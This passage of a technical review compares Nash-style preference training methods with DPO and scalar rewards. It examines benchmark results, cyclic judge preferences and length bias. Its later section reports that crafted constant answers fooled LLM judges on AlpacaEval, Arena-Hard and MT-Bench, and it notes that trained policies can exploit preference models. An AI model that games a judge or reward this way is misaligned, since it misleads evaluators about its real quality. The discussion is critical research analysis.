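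DENPO, a newer method, tries to improve exploration. A model that learns only from its own responses may never discover a good response that it rarely writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a preference game in which this problem is extreme. In that game, with a KL penalty strength of 0.01, INPO has at least a 90% chance of remaining a fixed distance from the Nash policy even after a billion samples. DENPO adds a policy that looks for opponents whose responses the model has not yet learned to handle. It also adds a term that makes the model's own recent responses more likely, which stabilizes the updates.

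Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DENPO and report consistent improvements over scalar-reward and Nash-style baselines with the same amount of compute. They also describe earlier work that found the same exploration problem in iterative DPO and addressed it with XPO, which keeps the scalar reward. Any advantage of DENPO over ordinary iterative DPO could therefore come from exploration alone.

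### The scores side by side

The table gives the final scores from each experiment. The last column lists what each DPO baseline has in common with the Nash-style runs from the same starting model. A dash means the main results don't include the figure.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC win rate, %) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Length (characters) | Shared with Nash-style runs |
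|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | None | 17.1 | 12.6 | 7.51 | 1,676 | |
| | Iterative DPO, SPPO's developers | 22.3 | – | 7.09 | 2,189 | Base, prompts, signal |
| | Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 26.4 | 20.7 | 7.58 | 2,736 | Base, prompts, signal |
| | SPPO, 3 rounds | 28.5 | 23.3 | 7.59 | 2,163 | |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 22.9 | – | – | 1,899 | |
| | SPPO, 3 rounds | 38.8 | – | – | 2,066 | |
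| Orca-2.5 (7B) | None | 10.8 | – | 6.88 | 1,174 | |
| | Offline DPO | 19.5 | – | 7.38 | 1,884 | Base, prompts, annotator |
| | DNO, 3 rounds | 22.6 | – | 7.48 | 2,228 | |
| | DNO, 6 rounds, more data | 33.1 | – | 6.97 | 2,683 | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 | – | Base; rest not specified |
| | SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 | – | |
| | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 | – | |
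| Llama-3-SFT (8B) | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 | – | Base; rest not specified |
| | SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 | – | |
| | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 | – | |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | None | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 | – | |
| | DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 | – | Base; rest not specified |
| | SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 | – | |
| | MNPO, 3 rounds | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 | – | |

Scores from different studies aren't comparable. The MNPO study used GPT-5-mini to judge its Gemma models, while the ONPO study used a version of GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The same model can score very differently under the two judges. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, has a length-controlled win rate of 30.9% in the ONPO study and 9.6% in the MNPO study.

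In every study, the Nash-style methods in the table beat that study's DPO baseline on AlpacaEval, by 1.1 to 20.3 points. On Arena-Hard, they range from 1.7 points behind DPO to 7.5 points ahead. The MT-Bench differences are much smaller, ranging from −0.11 to 0.50 when the offline baseline is excluded. The 0.50 lead is over a DPO model whose score had fallen well below where it started.

Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. If each AlpacaEval prompt is treated as a simple win or loss, a win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.3 points, or less if the models tend to do well on the same prompts. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the standard error of a difference is up to about 3 points. On MT-Bench, if individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 160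 grades has a standard error of about 0.16.

By that standard, SPPO's leads over Snorkel's model and MNPO's AlpacaEval lead over DPO are well within ordinary sampling error, while ONPO's AlpacaEval leads are well outside it. But these estimates cover only the variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining a model with a different random seed could also change its score, and the results tables give one figure per model, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Rosset and colleagues do show error bands in a chart of DNO's progress.

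Starting from an instruction-tuned model seems to shrink the lead over DPO on AlpacaEval. In the ONPO study, ONPO's lead was about half as large with Mistral-7B-Instruct as with Llama-3-SFT, and SPPO's fell from 10.2 points to 1.1. On Arena-Hard, though, both methods had larger leads with Mistral. The two models also come from different families, so instruction tuning may not have caused the change.

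In nearly all cases, the developers of the new method also trained the baselines. Other teams later used SPPO as a baseline, which provides a limited check on this. SPPO still beat DPO on AlpacaEval in every such comparison, but in the MNPO study it scored below both DPO and the untrained Gemma model on Arena-Hard.

None of the chat results in the table comes from human raters, and some scores suggest that the benchmarks are poor guides to general ability. ONPO's Llama model beats Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, 48.6% to 40.5%, but loses to it on Arena-Hard, 36.4% to 60.4%. In the MNPO study, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model beats GPT-5 on Arena-Hard, 52.3% to 41.4%, which MNPO's developers call surprising. GPT-5 is well ahead on the other two benchmarks.

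All the models these teams trained, including the one in the June 2026 paper by Nan and colleagues, have 7 to 9 billion parameters and derive from base models released in 2023 or 2024. The Arena-Hard scores in the table are all from v0.1, so they don't show whether the leads would hold on the newer prompts and judges of v2.0.

### Tests outside chat

Training a model to win comparisons can make it worse at other tasks, so most of these studies also test knowledge and reasoning. Average scores on these tests usually rise slightly after Nash-style training, but often because of a single test. In the ONPO study, the Mistral model's average over six tests rose from 54.6 to 55.4. All of that increase came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while the average of the other five tests fell by 0.2 points.

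MNPO's average over seven tests rose from 70.3 to 71.1. Nearly all of the increase came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where its score rose from 28.3% to 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with a 198-question test, on which the gain would be ten more correct answers. Without GPQA, MNPO's average is slightly below DPO's. The MNPO paper also emphasizes that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its score of 3.33% is one correct answer out of 30.

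Several methods lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, but SPPO did not. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, iterative DPO reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 32.3% and IPO reduced it to 37.5%, while SPPO finished at 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues' Mistral model started at 49.5% and fell to 45.7% with DPO and 47.8% with ONPO, but scored 49.9% with SPPO. DNO, which uses the DPO loss in practice, lowered Orca-2.5's accuracy from 63.5% to 54.2%.

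SPPO may therefore be better at preserving a model's existing skills, at least for models of this kind. The advantage doesn't extend to Nash-style methods in general, since DNO and ONPO both lost accuracy. It more likely comes from SPPO's loss, which sets a separate target for each response, while DPO, IPO, DNO and ONPO train only on the gap between two responses. Developers could use SPPO's loss with labels from a scalar reward model.

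## What a win rate against one fixed opponent can show

A Nash policy has to win at least half the time against every opponent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure wins against only one opponent, and MT-Bench usually uses none, so these benchmarks don't test whether a policy meets that requirement. This weakens the fourth premise, that benchmark gains show Nash-style training fixes a flaw in scalar rewards.

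In rock, paper, scissors, a policy can win every game against one fixed opponent and still be easy to beat. Suppose a benchmark's reference model always plays Rock. A policy that always plays Paper scores 100%, but it loses every game to one that always plays Scissors. The Nash policy plays each move a third of the time, so against Rock it wins, loses and draws equally often and scores 50%, counting a draw as half a win. A developer who turned the Paper policy into the Nash policy would therefore halve its benchmark score.

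In a game with cycles, then, a high score against a fixed reference is neither required of a Nash policy nor evidence of one. A score below 50% counts against a policy being Nash, because a Nash policy can't lose to the reference on average. SPPO's Mistral model and DNO's Orca model both had raw win rates below 35% on AlpacaEval, so neither is a Nash policy for AlpacaEval's judge. Their developers could fairly reply that the relevant opponents are policies a model of the same size could learn. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's reference, is not one of those, so win rates against it would then be no evidence either way.

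If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, always giving the highest-reward response is a Nash policy and also earns the highest win rate against any fixed opponent. A scalar reward favours the same policy, so Nash-style training has no flaw to correct.

### Cycles in AlpacaEval's judge

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval. For each instruction, they had GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo compare responses from three models at a time, in pairs. They showed each judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities.

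Their measure of hard non-transitivity is the share of instructions on which the three preferences violate transitivity. They treat any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so they also count cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. As with ELSPR's measure, a judge with a scalar score could produce that pattern. Without the tie band, almost all the remaining violations are true cycles.

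| Relative quality of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo, with tie band (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, without (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with tie band (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| A far above B, B close to C | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| A close to B, B far above C | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

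GPT-4 Turbo has some cyclic preferences, but they are rare and occur mostly among similar models. If the responses had a true order, independent errors in about 3% of comparisons would be enough to produce even the highest rate of cycles. The tie band also accounts for nearly all the difference between the two judges.

Xu and colleagues also measure soft non-transitivity. They use the BT formula to predict each pair's win probability from the other two, and average the distance between the predicted and observed probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 0.26. This measure tests the BT formula more than it tests transitivity. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C 99% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time, has a clear ranking, but its score would be almost three times that of the 70% cycle from earlier examples.

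Position bias accounts for part of the non-transitivity. With the three similar models, GPT-4 Turbo changed its preference in about 40% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. Its preferences were stable for all three pairs on only 217 of the 805 instructions, and 22 of its 23 cycles occurred on the other 588. Showing each pair in both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random. A preference that depends on response order is a judging error, whatever people's real preferences are like.

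Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is only part of the cause. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason before answering, its preferences became more stable, but violations without the tie band rose from 23 to 47. They suggest that the judge's criteria may themselves be cyclic when responses are close in quality. The single cycle on the 217 stable instructions is thin evidence for that. But stable instructions are probably mostly those where one response is clearly better, and real cycles are more likely between close responses, so the shortage of cycles there doesn't prove that the rest are errors.

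These results give some support to Nash-style training, because no scalar reward could reproduce all of GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise preferences. Cycles may also be more common in training than in this study, since the responses compared in training come mostly from a single model and are likely to be closer in quality. But training that preserves a judge's cycles may also preserve its errors.

### Changing the reference model

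Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept the same position between any two rankings. The researchers found no cycles among the models overall when they averaged judgments over both orders of presenting the responses. When they used one judgment per pair, in a random order, they found a cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

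They attribute the unstable rankings to the judge's non-transitive preferences, but a judge whose preferences are transitive on every prompt could produce them too. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are about maths and half are about writing. The judge ranks four models X, P, Y, Q from best to worst on every maths prompt, and P, Y, Q, X on every writing prompt. With P as the reference, X scores 50% and Y scores 0%. With Q as the reference, X still scores 50% but Y scores 100%. Changing the reference reverses the order of X and Y, even though the judge's preferences contain no cycle on any prompt. A cycle in the overall preferences between models could also arise because the models have different strengths on different prompts, just as Condorcet cycles can arise when voters rank candidates differently.

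Another cause is that some references provide little information. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the reference. They checked each resulting ranking against one based on all pairings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order, and the worst put 21. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't help rank the models it beat.

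A round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other, removes the dependence on a single reference. Xu and colleagues ran one with their 20 models, fitted BT scores to the results, and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking disagreed with the human one on 17 of the 190 pairs of models, and the length-controlled round-robin ranking disagreed on 13. The gain comes from averaging over many opponents, but the BT scores still can't represent a cycle between models.

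Defenders of fixed-reference benchmarks can point out that these differences are small. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but argue that averaging over hundreds of prompts still gives a practical approximation of overall quality. On its Lao-language benchmark, *LaoBench* (2025) found that using a second reference model changed the win rates but left the rankings largely stable. SPPO and ONPO also didn't train against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so a higher win rate against those answers is some evidence of general improvement.

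This is a good defence of using AlpacaEval to measure quality, and a large gain on the benchmark probably reflects a better chat model, at least by the judge's standards. But the defence works because a single ranking describes the models well enough for most purposes, so it gives no reason to think that the gain came from handling cyclic preferences.

Even as a measure of quality, a fixed reference is inefficient for comparing two similar methods, because only prompts where the two models get different results against it help tell them apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark with a typical reference would need about 1,140 prompts to detect a model that does better on 55% of those prompts, which is more than AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard has. They recommend comparing a new training method directly with a similar existing one, which here would mean comparing a Nash-trained model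 with one trained with iterative DPO.

### Published head-to-head results

The fullest published tournament is for summarisation, not chat. In the Nash-MD experiment described earlier, Munos and colleagues compared every pair of 14 policies, with 2,000 comparisons per pair. The policy trained with ordinary RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model, at 99.0%, while the best Nash-MD policy had 98.2%. But the Nash-MD policy won 59.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy, and it also beat the other 12. A benchmark that compared policies only with the starting model would have ranked the RLHF policy first.

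Both policies in this reversal beat the starting model almost every time, so their win rates against it can differ only slightly. Cycles don't explain the reversal. The tournament does contain some, but only among four nearly tied policies. For example, the RLHF policy beat one trained by self-play 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat an averaged policy 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so all three leads could easily be chance.

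One of the 14 policies had trained only against the starting model. It had the lowest win rate against that model, 94.3%, and lost to every other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect it had learned to exploit the preference model used in training. They also caution that the RLHF and Nash-style policies learned from different models of preference, so the tournament doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

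*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) reports head-to-head tests of general instruction-following with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. It points out that Nash-MD and INPO are designed to find the Nash policy of a game with a KL penalty, and that this policy may win less than half the time against some opponents once the penalty is removed. For example, the regularised policy calculated earlier for the 70% cycle loses about 59% of comparisons to a policy that always gives C.

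*COMAL* solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. If each game is solved exactly and some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce, the successive policies converge to a Nash policy of the original game. In its experiments, *COMAL* reports win rates above 50% against DPO, iterative IPO and INPO after up to 42 rounds of training. These comparisons test the Nash claim much more closely than an AlpacaEval score does, but the opponents weren't trained to beat the COMAL model. Methods that seek a Nash policy can also lose such comparisons, as SPPO did to iterative IPO under PairRM.

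### Searching for an opponent that wins

No tournament can include every possible opponent, so game theorists measure how badly a policy could lose. A policy's exploitability, in its simplest form, is

max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

Exploitability is 0 for a Nash policy, 0.5 for "always Paper", and 0.2 for a policy that always gives A in the 70% cycle. Nan and colleagues define their theoretical goal using the duality gap, which is exactly twice the exploitability when there is no KL penalty. For their trained chat models, however, they report scores on the usual three benchmarks. They also used a scalar reward model to label the training pairs.

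Exploitability can be calculated exactly only in small games. For larger ones, *NashPG* (2025) freezes the policy and uses reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. The same could be done with a chat model by rewarding a second model whenever the preference model prefers its response. If this opponent won 65% of comparisons on new prompts, the original model would not be a Nash policy for that preference model. If it won only 50%, training might have failed to find a stronger opponent, so the test can refute the Nash claim but not prove it. People would also need to check the winning responses, because an opponent can win by exploiting errors in the preference model. No one seems to have published such a test of a Nash-trained chat model.

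A Nash policy may also have to mix its responses in the right proportions, which language models often do badly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models in a version of matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. For each prompt, the study based the opponent's move on half of the model's replies and measured the opponent's winnings against the other half, so that chance patterns wouldn't inflate the result. The opponents earned 16% to 56% more than they would have in equilibrium. When the models had access to a randomiser, the figures ranged from −1.5% to 14%. These models hadn't trained on a preference game, but researchers could use the same method to test one that had.

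The most direct test would compare a Nash-trained model with a matched scalar-trained one on two sets of prompts. The repeated human comparisons described earlier would confirm that preferences among responses form a cycle for each prompt in one set and a consistent ranking for each prompt in the other. Researchers would sample many responses to each prompt from both models, since one response per prompt, which is all AlpacaEval compares, can't show whether a model mixes its answers properly. If Nash-style training works by handling cycles, the Nash-trained model should be harder to beat on the cyclic prompts, and its advantage should shrink or disappear on the others.

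## Length bias and other judge biases in the reported gains

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, so a training method can raise a model's benchmark scores by making it write more. Such a gain is not evidence against scalar rewards, because a scalar reward can also represent a preference for length. If a judge always chose the longer answer, its preferences would rank answers consistently, and the number of characters could serve as the reward.

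### How length affects judgments and training

Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking the same models for longer or shorter answers. AlpacaEval's baseline is GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, so the model's raw win rate against them starts at 50%. It rose to 64.3% when the model was prompted to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was prompted to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

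Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates two factors that raise an answer's win rate: desirability, which covers qualities such as trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which does. People also tend to prefer longer answers, and according to Dubois and colleagues, this is why AlpacaEval's developers didn't control for length at first. The problem became clear once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, where models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

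Training can amplify even a weak preference for length. Suppose a preference model's scores have only a 0.3 correlation with length, and both are normally distributed. Among five responses to a prompt, the highest and lowest scores are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, so the highest-scoring response is longer than the lowest-scoring one by about 0.7 standard deviations of length. Training on such pairs makes long responses more likely, so the next round starts from a model that already writes longer responses.

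The training loss may add to this. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that DPO and similar losses reward a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and that a model can widen the gap by lengthening its outputs. In their reimplementation of DNO, one model's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

Scalar reward models and pairwise preference models can both learn a preference for length from their training data, so none of this depends on which one supplies the preference signal.

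### The length correction

AlpacaEval's length-controlled (LC) win rate comes from a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ_x).

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is negative when the tested model is weaker. With this term alone, the formula would be the Bradley–Terry (BT) model applied to models instead of responses.

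The second term is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The tanh function levels off, with a value of 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two, and never more than 1. The regression therefore assumes that extending an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's hardly changes the judge's preference.

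In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this model. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

To correct for length, they set Δ to zero, which removes the second term:

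LC win rate = 100 × the average over x of σ(θ + ψ · γ_x).

For example, if θ = −0.8, φ = 0.6 and we ignore the instruction's difficulty, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted 41% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 31%.

The correction works well in several tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score varies only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's human ranking rises from 0.94 to 0.98. Claude 3 Opus, which writes short answers, rises from 29.0% to 40.4%. Three of the models in the top 15 had been trained with PairRM, the small pairwise model that also labelled SPPO's training pairs. All three wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo and lost 2.4 to 4.9 points.

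However, the correction doesn't remove the whole effect of asking for detail. With the detailed prompt, Claude 2.1's LC win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3%, and that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. The extra detail may have made some answers better, but a lead of two or three points, such as SPPO's over Snorkel's DPO model, is still smaller than what Claude 2.1 or GPT-4 gained from a change of prompt.

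The correction uses a regression to compare answers as if they had the same length. If a model wins because its longer answers are more complete, the correction may remove that advantage along with the judge's bias.

The regression is least reliable when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. In that case, tanh(Δ/s) is close to 1 on almost every instruction, so the data can't separate the effect of length, φ, from the model's general advantage, θ. Dubois and colleagues add a penalty that keeps φ small, so the regression will tend to attribute the wins to θ, and the corrected score will be too high.

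The penalty makes the LC win rate harder to game. Without it, a developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave only its good ones at full length, and the regression would attribute the losses to shortness. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but an LC win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

Arena-Hard has an optional correction, called style control, that adds the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the regression that computes the models' scores. It estimates one set of style effects for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each. The standard Arena-Hard v0.1 score is a win rate without this correction, and MT-Bench's grades have no correction for length or style. A lead on either benchmark may therefore include an effect of length that AlpacaEval's LC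 win rate would mostly remove.

### The same chat model with a BT or GPM signal

An experiment in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* shows how much the correction can matter. It trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference signals from either a BT reward model or GPM, the embedding model that can represent cyclic preferences. Both preference models come in 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and each version is used to train the chat model with two algorithms for three rounds.

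One algorithm, SPPO, uses estimated win rates. The other, General Preference Optimization (GPO), instead uses the average preference score, where a score is the number that the logistic function would turn into a probability. Scores aren't limited to between 0 and 1, so large advantages count for more. With a BT signal, the average score is a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses sampled for that prompt, so BT with GPO is a scalar-reward method throughout.

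The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Before this training, the chat model had an LC win rate of 23.07%, a raw win rate of 23.34% and an average answer length of 1,959. The paper labels the lengths as tokens, but they are almost certainly characters, since the SPPO paper reports 1,899 characters for the same starting model.

| Signal size, algorithm, round | LC, BT (%) | LC, GPM (%) | Raw, BT (%) | Raw, GPM (%) | Length, BT | Length, GPM |
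|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO, 1 | 31.95 | 30.87 | 31.59 | 32.48 | 1,939 | 2,066 |
| 2B, SPPO, 2 | 36.00 | 34.54 | 36.77 | 40.76 | 2,032 | 2,301 |
| 2B, SPPO, 3 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO, 1 | 34.01 | 35.27 | 33.08 | 37.95 | 1,929 | 2,102 |
| 2B, GPO, 2 | 38.90 | 36.77 | 39.90 | 42.96 | 2,049 | 2,343 |
| 2B, GPO, 3 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
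| 8B, SPPO, 1 | 32.20 | 33.48 | 27.83 | 30.85 | 1,740 | 1,861 |
| 8B, SPPO, 2 | 39.75 | 37.93 | 36.95 | 38.38 | 1,868 | 2,029 |
| 8B, SPPO, 3 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO, 1 | 36.32 | 36.00 | 30.37 | 33.19 | 1,702 | 1,850 |
| 8B, GPO, 2 | 41.79 | 40.81 | 40.11 | 42.80 | 1,933 | 2,115 |
| 8B, GPO, 3 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

GPM has the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but BT has the higher LC win rate in 10 of them. GPM's answers are longer every time, by 7% to 65%.

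GPM's LC win rate falls relative to BT's as the difference in length grows. The average difference in length is about 140 characters in the first round, 230 in the second and 630 in the third. On average, GPM's LC win rate is 0.3 points higher than BT's in the first round, 1.6 points lower in the second and 3.2 points lower in the third. Its average raw lead is 2.8 or 2.9 points in every round.

With the smaller signals and SPPO, GPM's second-round model has a raw win rate of 40.8%, close to the 42.1% of BT's third-round model. But the GPM model's answers are 165 characters longer on average, and its LC win rate is 5.5 points lower, so GPM isn't just reaching the same results as BT in fewer rounds.

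*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports in its abstract that training with GPO and GPM improves on BT models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The raw win rates support this, and the paper relies on them when discussing its results. On the length-controlled (LC) win rate, however, GPM with GPO beats BT with GPO in only one of six comparisons. By the third round, BT with GPO, the scalar combination, also has a higher LC win rate than GPM with SPPO, by 6.2 points with the smaller signals and 0.9 with the larger ones.

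These results are too few to establish that BT is the better signal. Each round continues from the previous one, so the 12 comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs. BT finishes ahead in all four, which would happen one time in 16 if each outcome were a coin flip. The largest difference, 4.5 points, is about twice the standard error estimated earlier for two models on AlpacaEval.

GPM's developers acknowledge the difference in length. They suggest that because GPM describes a response with several numbers, it might better recognise comprehensive answers that are helpful, detailed and well written at once. The LC win rate would then penalise a real improvement. This is possible, but a scalar reward can also give comprehensive answers higher scores, and the experiment includes no separate check that GPM's longer answers were more useful.

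The MT-Bench results offer little support for that explanation. MT-Bench doesn't correct for length, yet BT has the higher average grade in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all six with the larger signals. The model with the longest answers, at 3,249 characters, has the lowest grade, 7.54, compared with 8.03 for the starting model.

That same model shows that the regression has difficulty with long answers. The correction reduced its win rate by only 2.6 points, compared with 10.5 points for the model with 2,582-character answers. A few extremely long answers may have raised the average length and inflated the standard deviation used to scale length differences. For example, if length differences usually have a standard deviation of 800 characters and 5% of answers become 20,000 characters longer, the standard deviation rises to about 4,400. An ordinary difference of 800 characters then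 gives a tanh value of 0.18 instead of 0.76. To make the same correction for that difference, φ would have to be about four times as large, which the penalty discourages.

### Other judges and a change to the loss

An appendix to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* repeats the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPM again has the higher raw win rate in all 12 cases. BT has the higher LC win rate in 8, including all four in the final round, though one of those leads is only 0.1 points. (The starting model's LC figure is identical for the two judges, while its raw win rates differ by nearly nine points, so the appendix may have copied it by mistake.)

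The developers also tried dividing the policy's log-probability ratio by the length of the response, in a single round with the smaller signals. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this lowered GPM's first-round LC win rate from 55.66% to 45.55% and BT's from 53.15% to 45.51%, removing most of GPM's lead. It did not make the answers shorter. The developers still interpret the result as a sign that length normalisation can help.

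Later evidence is slightly better for GPM. In the SPPO experiments by Huang and colleagues described earlier, GPM had small LC leads over BT. The leads are too small to fit easily with a large benefit from representing cycles, but they are evidence against BT being reliably better.

Changing the judge is only a partial check on length bias, since the new judge may share it. Dubois and colleagues validated their correction with AlpacaEval's standard judge and baseline, so its close match with human rankings may not carry over to other judges. Tsai and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as judge and did not run a human study, suggest comparing answers of matched length. If people still preferred GPM's answers to BT answers of the same length, length could not explain that preference.

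### Gains that length doesn't explain

Some of the gains from Nash-style training clearly remain after the length correction. Wu and colleagues used SPPO to raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC score by 15.9 points, while its answers grew only 9% longer. Those answers average 2,066 characters, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049, so the regression has little length difference to correct.

Controlling for length even widens SPPO's lead over Snorkel's iterative DPO model, whose answers are longer, from less than a point to 2.1 points. The judge's preference for length was therefore hiding part of SPPO's advantage.

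DNO's largest gain depends more on the regression, because the model's answers more than doubled in length. The main results for ONPO and MNPO don't include answer lengths, so it is difficult to judge how much the correction affects their reported gains.

One of the clearest gains without longer answers comes from a scalar reward. Training with SPPO on the 8-billion-parameter BT signal raised the LC win rate from 23.1% to 42.6%, while the average length went from 1,959 to 1,948 characters. Neither longer answers nor a preference model that can represent cycles explains this gain.

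### Answers that win without being good

Automatic judges may also favour an answer's style over its factual accuracy, according to the documentation for AlpacaEval's software, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*. Dubois and colleagues say their regression could include other features, such as lists, but the standard LC win rate corrects only for length.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from MT-Bench's developers) reports a much more extreme failure. The paper tested "null models", which ignore the prompt and always give the same answer. An answer that only tried to persuade the judge won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. But an answer designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified score at the time was 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on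 MT-Bench's opening questions.

Length control made the AlpacaEval result worse. Because the answer was short, the correction added almost ten points to the raw win rate of 76.9%. The researchers had refined the answer on prompts from UltraFeedback, so the attack also worked without access to the benchmark's instructions.

Nash-style models were not built to deceive a judge in this way, and nothing in the reported results suggests that they learned to. But training against one language model judge and testing with another can still reward milder tricks that work on both. Dropping the scalar reward doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't prevent other forms of overoptimization.

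### Judges related to the training data

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges are clearly biased towards student models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. The bias is stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and is particularly hard to detect in subjective questions. Tsai and colleagues cite average leakage scores of about 24% when the same model generates the data and judges the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models belong to the same family. These scores come from other experiments, so one can't subtract them from a win rate on AlpacaEval.

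DNO is the Nash-style method most exposed to this problem, because GPT-4 Turbo helped train the model and then judged it. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both annotator and judge, but also tried other annotators with the same judge. The LC win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose by 13.6 points with GPT-4o as annotator and by 8.4 points with Llama 3.1 70B as annotator. For a Mistral model, switching the annotator from GPT-4o to Mistral Large reduced the gain from 11.7 points to 9.5.

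Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the judge label the pairs. The remaining difference could come from leakage or from less accurate labels. Leakage could also have come through the teacher responses, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote them in the runs with other annotators.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is a related bias. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge five models, using GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus. But it also scored the other models generously, and still ranked itself below both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

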